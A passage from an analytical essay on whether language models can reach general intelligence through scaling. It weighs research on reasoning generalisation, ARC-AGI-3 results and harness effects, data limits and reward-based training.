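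o1 handled rare versions of tasks much better than earlier models did. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% on the first task and 99.9% on the second. However, it needed far more tokens for the second, and it was still less accurate on rare versions when the problems were harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

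Ciphers can also separate how hard a task is from how often people write about it. A longer shift takes more steps to undo, but a shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. A model that only counted letters would get steadily worse as the shift grew, while one that relied only on memory would do well on the common shifts. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found signs of both memorisation and reasoning.

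### Training on a known corpus

None of these researchers could check what the commercial models had read. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem by training their own models on text they had generated. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose team removed programs from a corpus.)

The models' training text consisted of short strings of letters and two operations, one that shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet and one that moves the first letter to the end. The models learned to apply two operations in a row, writing out the intermediate step. For example, shifting "MOTH" gives "ZBGU", and moving the first letter then gives "BGUZ".

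When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got both the working and the answer right every time. The results changed completely when the pairs were new:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% |
| Shift–shift, shift–move, move–shift | Move–move | 0.01% |
| Shift–shift | Shift–move | 0% |
| Shift–shift | Move–move | 0% |

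The second row shows a test that combined familiar skills in a new way. The models' working was always right, but their final answers were nearly always wrong. The team thinks the models fell back on the most similar pair they had practised.

Models could also get the right answer through the wrong steps. Shifting each letter along the alphabet and then moving the first letter to the end turns "MOTH" into "BGUZ", and so does doing the two operations in the opposite order. Models that had practised only one order always gave the right answer when asked for the other, but the steps they wrote out never matched the operations in the question.

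Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters until their working was the usual length, much like someone following a convention without knowing the reason for it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning works on problems close to the training data and becomes fragile further away. They support this with a theorem:

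test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Δ measures how much the test differs from the training data, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

The theorem sets an upper limit on the loss, so it can guarantee success on familiar tasks but can't show that a model will fail on unfamiliar ones. When Δ is above one-half, 2BΔ is greater than B, the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information. This includes a completely new pair of operations, for which Δ is 1. The evidence for the conclusion therefore has to come entirely from the experiments.

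The failure in these experiments doesn't seem to depend on the size of the network. Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and got similar results when they trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) on their artificial data.

But large models differ from these small ones in training data as well as size. When a corpus has only two operations, memorizing three pairs is easier for a model than learning to combine operations in general. A model trained on thousands of operations in millions of combinations can't memorize them all, just as Gwern's imaginary model couldn't store all the arithmetic on the internet. Training Llama on the artificial task doesn't answer this objection, because those examples were narrow too. The researchers caution that their letters and operations may not capture the variety of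 ordinary language.

When a tiny amount of data about the new pairs was added, about 15 examples in every 100,000, the models quickly learned to handle them. Both sides can use this result. Defenders of the argument from genre can point out that the models still needed those examples. But a web-sized corpus contains a few examples of a great many things, so models trained on it may rarely face a combination as new as those in this experiment.

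### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program that predicts planetary positions also learns the law of gravitation. They simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

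Then they trained it a little further on a small set of examples to give the force acting on a planet at each point of its orbit. According to Newton, this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the model had already learned something equivalent to this law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead its predicted forces were poor. The team used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the formulas it found bore no resemblance to Newton's law. They also varied from one part of the data to another.

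The more general version of the test works like this:

1. Train a model to predict sequences that come from a known system, such as the moves of the board game Othello.
2. Invent a small task in which the right answer depends only on the state of the system, which in Othello is the position on the board.
3. Train the model further on a few examples of the task and see how it answers for other sequences.
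4. Repeat this with many invented tasks.

When the answers are simply 0 or 1, two scores summarise the result:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A model that always answers 0 would get full marks for the first and nothing for the second, so a model needs to do well on both. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a player who understood the game would treat those sequences alike. The models' answers depended mainly on which moves were legal next, and the models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This is enough to predict a legal move, and it is close to what the argument from genre claims about text.

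The orbit result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. But the simulation made it unusually easy to predict accurately without the law. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another because it is so small, so each planet repeats the same ellipse and a model can predict its position by continuing the curve. These small pulls matter in the real solar system, where astronomers found Neptune by working out what was disturbing the path of Uranus. Learning about gravity would help a model more if it had to predict such disturbances, or the tides as well as the planets.

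*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the model's failure to its inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to prefer some patterns to others. If changing these biases is enough to solve the problem, the failure came from how the model learned to predict rather than from prediction itself. That would still count against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which developers need only add a larger network and more data.

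### Better players than the people it learned from

A model can surpass the best people in its corpus, which it could not do if it only imitated them. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed this with models trained to predict the next move in records of chess games. Some of them played better than the players whose games they had learned from.

This depended on how the researchers picked moves from the model's predictions. They used a low temperature, a setting that makes likely moves even more likely:

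new probability of a move ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

With T = 1, nothing changes. Suppose that in some position, 40% of players find the best move and the others spread their choices evenly over six different mistakes, at 10% each. A model that copied these proportions would find the best move 40% of the time. With T = 0.25, each probability goes to the fourth power:

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 6 × 0.1⁴) = 0.0256 / 0.0262 ≈ 0.98

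The model now finds the best move 98% of the time, even if no single player does. The players' mistakes differ, so they mostly cancel out, as in a vote. Different players may also be good at different parts of the game, and the model can combine their strengths.

Voting stops working when people share a mistake. If 70% of players fall for the same trap and 30% avoid it, then with T = 0.25 the model avoids it only 3% of the time, whereas copying the players in their usual proportions would avoid it 30% of the time. Voting also can't select a move that nobody considered. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that errors can be removed, but have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

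So janus was right that a model could be better than every writer in its corpus, but the chess result is a more modest way of doing this than discovering that the moon causes the tides. It is closer to what nost expected in 2021, when he predicted that larger models would "de-noise" the strengths of smaller ones. The result is also a new level of skill at a familiar task, and chess has one of the largest collections of records of any game.

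### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark that comes closest to a task with no written precedent. It is the third in a series that Chollet began, and Henry, Wexler and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*. In its simple games, a player has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and then reach it. The games rely only on the kind of basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with.

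People with no preparation solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level of a game that a model completes,

score = (actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

up to a maximum of 1. The comparison is with the second-best of ten people who were playing the game for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as this person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so trying everything at random earns very little.

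In the results published at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of the models, at 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In March this looked like strong support for the argument from genre, because models that could pass law exams had failed almost completely at games that people found easy.

The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Score on the official test |
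|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the Astra result and a second result for the same model, 99.9%.

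The two Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Apparently Astra could work out nearly every game, but with the standard harness it often lost track of what it had learned. The amount of reasoning per move mattered much more with the standard harness, where Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 38.6% at the medium one. With the other harness, it scored at least 98.4% at both settings.

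OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with two general settings changed. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that the rules forbid a harness designed for the benchmark, but that settings available to every customer are fair.

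His distinction is sensible. With a harness that people had built by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the intelligence came from the people who built the harness. Memory that works for any task, by contrast, doesn't provide a solution to a particular game. Still, only scores from the same harness are comparable. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out, though it also reports the 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a huge improvement.

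ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the behaviour of unfamiliar games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra. Playing this way is what one would hope to see from a general method, and it is hard to describe as following the conventions of existing text about the game.

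### How new were the games by September?

A defender of the argument from genre can reply that ARC-AGI-3 had become a genre by then. Its format and 25 sample games had been public since March. A company could have invented thousands of similar games, paid people to explain how they solved them, and rewarded its models for exploring well. The Decoder suggests that something like this may explain part of Opus 5's improvement, though it has no evidence that Anthropic trained on the actual test games.

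The best support for this reply comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on genre-specific data, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

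The argument from genre predicts this weakness for new combinations. But the evidence comes from Opus 5 on a few games, and Astra, a later model, scored twice as high on the official test. Practice on similar games doesn't make the test worthless, because a model that had practised a thousand of them would still have to discover the rules of the next one. Only games of a clearly different type could show how far the skill extends.

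This is harder to judge under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes a system's earlier experience into account. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game but not how much it practised beforehand, so Astra may need fewer actions than most people while having had far more preparation.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few problems outside a computer are like that. Still, the original prediction that a model would fail, or nearly fail, at discovering rules nobody had explained to it is no longer true for games of this type.

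### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are novel in a different way, because a model can't have read an answer that nobody has written. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The conjecture is that, in any network that stays connected after losing any one line, one can choose a collection of closed loops that together pass along each line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge belongs to two faces.

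This is OpenAI's account of its own model, but the company has published the proof, and mathematicians can check each step without knowing anything about the training data. That is an important advantage over ARC-AGI-3, where outsiders have to guess how much the model had been trained on similar tasks.

If the proof is correct, the averaging that improved the chess models can't explain it by itself, because averaging failed attempts at a proof doesn't produce one. The model could have combined results that different mathematicians knew separately, much as janus imagined a model combining the tide tables with the phases of the moon. That would be a new combination of familiar skills, and it would support the scaling argument.

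But proofs are also a well-established genre, and mathematicians have written a great deal about this conjecture, so even a difficult new theorem can be closer to a model's training text than a simple game is. Alberto found it strange that a model could make progress on open mathematical problems and still score 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play. The argument from genre explains this well, because it predicts that a model's difficulties depend on what people have written about rather than on what they find hard. Part of the gap, though, came from the harness, since the same model scored 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning between moves.

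## Were the gains of 2025 and 2026 due to more text?

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had trouble sorting five numbers. In 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Developers changed much more than the size of the model and the corpus in those six years, so the improvement does not by itself confirm that general intelligence can be learned from text.

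Developers now train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. They also train on images and video, and on text generated by other models, which can help far more than extra web pages, as the experiment with latent thoughts showed for a small model. The finished model can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it often has tools such as a search engine or a place to run programs. A model that multiplies two long numbers by running a program has not learned multiplication from text, although it may have learned to program that way.

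A sceptic can't credit these additions with all the gains either, because each starts from a model already trained on much of the web. Separating the effect of the additions from that of text would require comparing a current base model trained only on human writing with older ones, and companies rarely release such models. Epoch AI (2026) links the faster progress on leading benchmarks in 2025 to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series. That is a remark in an annual report, not a measurement, and it doesn't separate the effects of reward-based training and longer computation, which reasoning models combine.

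### How much text is left?

Developers looked beyond text partly because they expected to run short of it. At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet".

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to estimate when this would happen. In the version they revised in 2024, they start from the size of Google's index:

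250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, so they ran a simulation that varied them, and it gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is junk. They think developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without harming the model. On the other hand, a model can read the same page more than once, which they count as multiplying the stock by three to five. With middle values for both adjustments, this comes to

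510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore put the median date for models using the whole stock at 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

The forecast covers only public text that people wrote. It excludes images and video, which the same team estimates at roughly 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens. It also assumes that developers' demand for text will keep growing 2.4-fold a year. Still, the direction is hard to dispute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

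The obvious response is to repeat the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over a corpus are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit shrinks quickly. Kim and colleagues tested what happens beyond that point by giving their models only 200 million tokens of web pages and as much computing as they could use. With ordinary settings, too many passes or too large a model made the loss on unseen text rise again, because the models were fitting the particular pages instead of learning patterns that held elsewhere.

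Two changes helped. The team raised weight decay, which discourages memorising by continually pulling a network's parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual value. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss they could reach this way. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one with 73 billion.

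These models were tiny by commercial standards. The more recent *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on at most 3 billion tokens, and it warns that the best settings can require too many sequential training steps to be practical. Even if a fivefold saving carried over to the largest models, it would cover less than two years of growth at the old rate.

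Pretraining may also have grown more slowly after GPT-4 for reasons other than a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls the slowdown "a pause, not a halt", and attributes it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for three months. Using a hundred times as much computing power would take about 800,000 newer chips for a similar period, more than OpenAI was thought to own. A company that hasn't done a training run of that size hasn't tested whether more pretraining would still be worthwhile.

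### How training by reward works

The most important of the cheaper ways was probably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reward-based training for short. A common version works like this:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of software with tests to pass.
2. Have the model attempt it several times, typically 8 or 16, writing out its working each time.
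3. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Compare each attempt with the others in its group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
6. Repeat with new problems and the adjusted model.

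If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

In pretraining, the text supplies a target for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a solution thousands of tokens long gets a single score. A useless detour therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. But nobody has to have written the solution down, so a model can practise the working that authors leave out, including noticing a mistake and starting again, if this leads to more right answers.

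Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns nothing from the rewards if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already sometimes solves. This raises the suspicion that reward-based training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

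### Did it add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary score. With a large k, pass@k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%.

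The two measures can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Base model | After reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts rose, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On a well-known mathematics contest, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's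 solutions.

With so many attempts, a model might get the right number by luck, so the team read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass all its tests.

This paper supports the extraction claim, though people usually take it as bad news about reward-based training. If the base model could already solve the problems, then pretraining had taught it how, and the reward only made it do so more often. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, one of the base models in these experiments, had trained partly on mathematical text that an earlier model had generated, so an ability already in the base model may not have been learned from human writing.

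A team at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion a month later in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, whereas Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data.

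Some later work questions whether pass@k can settle the matter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 should be expected to fall even if a model is learning new things. If one in eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 any further, but it can make the model concentrate on a few approaches and lose the rare successes on other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

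Meanwhile, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although more problems dropped out than came in. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model with a success rate of 0.2% will fail 256 times in a row more often than not. Their other experiment is better. When they updated the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (In Cai's version of the method these problems would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, so presumably failure alone could push the model away from what it had tried.)

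Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how a new ability could come from old ones. Like janus in the reply to nost, they point out that gains on single steps multiply over a long task. If the success rate on each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%. They trained models by reward on single operations in invented systems, including one based on Rubik's Cube, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on single steps predicted success on the whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

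By Yue's standard, though, the five-step example is hardly a new ability, because the untrained model would have a 46% chance of solving such a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The case is much stronger with ten steps, where training raises that chance from about 0.15% to over 99.9%. It seems pedantic to insist that the model could already solve such problems before training.

A controlled experiment helps to explain why the studies disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained them by reward on problems from different ranges:

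- On problems of the length used in pretraining, no amount of reward-based training raised pass@128. It only raised pass@1.
- Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 both on those and on problems with up to 20 operations.
- Training on problems far beyond the model's reach brought little or no gain.

So both camps could be right about the problems they tested. Reward-based training extends what a model can do when it uses problems that the model nearly always fails but occasionally solves. If pretraining already covered the problems, reward-based training does little more than make the model more reliable.

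The effect on agents, systems that take actions and see the results, looks small so far. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model could answer 77 out of 100 and the reward-trained model 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about one time in five, though the team calls the expansion substantial. Their evidence that the training method matters is firmer, since a copy of the model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions could answer only 73.

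Cai and colleagues report much larger gains. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward-based training lowered it by half a point. But before each round of training, they showed the model a small number of problems at the limit of its ability, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can add abilities, so this result doesn't show that reward alone can add them.

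These papers agree more than their titles suggest. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says that models may learn from rewards to combine skills they picked up in pretraining, but that the extent to which they can learn completely new skills "remains unclear". If that is right, text supplied most of the individual steps, and reward made them reliable enough to combine. Anyone who credits only the text has to explain why the base model so rarely completes the whole sequence of steps.

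### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Mathematics suits reward-based training because answers are easy to check, but general intelligence would require the gains to carry over to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved comparably on other tasks. Models trained by reward generally did better on other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

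Those models differed in many ways, so the team ran its own comparison. They took a base model with 14 billion parameters and trained two copies on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a stronger model, and the other received only a reward for right answers. These are average scores, on four tests in each row:

| | Base model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
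| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the reward-trained model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

The imitator became worse at following instructions and answering simple questions. It seemed to carry over habits from mathematical solutions. The reward-trained model improved in every row. Its predictions also stayed much closer to the base model's, which fits the idea that it was making better use of what it had already learned.

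Two-thirds of the reward-trained model's gain on other reasoning comes from one planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7%. The imitator gained even more on that test. A base model often fails to answer in the form a test requires, so both copies may just have learned to answer in that form. Programming is better evidence, because the reward-trained model rose from 29.7% to 40.6% there while the imitator fell to 21.9%.

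The comparison counts slightly against the scaling argument, because the imitator learned from text token by token, as in pretraining, and what it learned generalized less. But its text was all of one kind, and the scaling argument relies on variety.

### Who still expects scaling to be enough?

Several well-known researchers think that larger language models will not be enough, and their reasons have little in common.

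Yann LeCun objects to models predicting the next word. He wants a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses between them using those predictions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used an early version of this design, built at Meta, to move objects it had never seen. Supporters hope for systems that can do things like plan a product launch, and moving objects is still a long way from that.

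Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, object to learning from people at all. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that imitating human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They think an agent should learn over long periods from the results of its own actions, with rewards that come from its surroundings rather than from a human judge. Reward-based training on mathematics problems partly fits this description, but each problem is separate and over in minutes, so the system doesn't build up experience over a long period as it works.

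Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to establish scaling, now thinks the bottleneck is ideas. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and saying it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He has also said that models generalise far worse than people, and that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

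Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the least hostile of the group to language models. He told Patel in 2025 that useful agents were about a decade away, mainly because current ones lack several things a colleague would have, such as the ability to remember what people tell them. He thinks reward-based training is a very wasteful way to learn, and compares it to sucking supervision through a straw, since the only feedback on a whole solution is one bit about the final answer.

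Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) claims that LeCun's view of scaling is "more or less consensus at this point". This is one journalist's impression, and the heads of two leading companies disagree. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that OpenAI's chief executive told a Stanford audience that betting against the scaling of language models seemed misguided to him. His main evidence that such models can discover new things was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. He conceded that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require a lot of judgment.

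Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made similar remarks, according to the same report. He has argued for years that clever methods matter less than a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, plentiful and varied data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales. Predicting text is one such objective, and earning rewards is another. When Altman or Amodei defends scaling in 2026, he is defending scaling the whole training process. Altman's conjecture is good evidence that this process can produce new knowledge, but poor evidence that text alone can. LeCun's prediction that nobody will get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" is also harder to test than it used to be, because the companies now do more than scale LLMs.

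In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) asks whether anyone will want to keep paying the rising cost of training. Airliners got faster for decades, then stopped at about the speed of the Boeing 747 because supersonic flight cost too much for the time it saved. Training costs for language models rise about fivefold each year, yet many people already have a model that does what they need. The computing required for a given level of performance also halves roughly every eight months, so matching today's best model should take about an eighth as much computing in two years. Raffel suggests working on smaller models instead.

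He accepts that further scaling could lead to superhuman performance, so he isn't arguing that text or scale is insufficient. His essay bears on the feasibility claim, which depends on money as well as on text and chips. His comparison with airlines works best for tasks like finding a taco recipe, where a better answer is worth little. A company that expected its next model to do original research would have a reason to pay for it that airlines lacked.

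### Are training tasks a new kind of genre?

The argument from genre may also apply to reward-based training. This training has no corpus for a model to imitate, but its tasks have their own conventions. A contest problem fits into a paragraph, contains everything the solver needs, and has one short answer that a program can compare with the official one. Few problems at work are like this. Contest problems and their solutions arguably form a genre whose purpose is to satisfy the program that checks the answer.

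On this view, a model should do best on the kinds of tasks its developers have built with answers that can be checked automatically, and worse on other tasks, even those people find no harder. This matches Ng's picture of abilities added one at a time, except that they come from practice instead of text. Altman's concession about long tasks that need judgment also fits, though such tasks are hard for other reasons too.

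Some evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features that appeared during reward-based training and presents them as newly built reasoning. One responds to the formula "The final answer is", another to headings such as "Identify the condition", and a third to the phrase "we can write" before an equation. These phrases seem to be conventions for writing out a solution, though they may accompany real reasoning, since breaking a problem into parts usually helps.

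The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Their word problems used the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on long problems in one setting and varying amounts of very simple problems in another, then trained them by reward on both. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models' method for solving the problems did not carry over to it. At 1%, the method carried over even to the hardest problems, although the models had seen only the simplest ones in that setting during pretraining.

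Supporters of either argument can cite this result, as they could when a few examples taught the letter-shifting models new pairs of operations. The model needed some exposure to the setting, though very little, and it transferred a method for problems ten times as long. But 1% of a large corpus is still a lot of text, and nobody knows whether the threshold is a share of the corpus or a number of examples.

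The other results are mixed. Huan's model practised only mathematics and became better at programming. Zhai's model practised searching and solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems both before and after, though that score left limited room for improvement.

A better test would take many task families, such as contest mathematics, scheduling, card games and software repair, and keep a few of them out of training. Researchers would train one model on 10 families, another on 100 and a third on 1,000, with the same total amount of practice. If performance on the excluded families kept rising with the number of families in training, the models would be learning something general. If performance depended only on how closely an excluded family resembled the most similar family in training, the training tasks would be working as genres, and adding families would help only by making a close match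 more likely.

The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as close, for the same reason as with text. They should also include some excluded tasks that people can judge but no program can check, such as deciding which of two research projects to drop. Companies already have much of the data for such a study, because they know which environments they built and when. Outsiders lack this data, so for now they can run the study properly only on models they have trained themselves.
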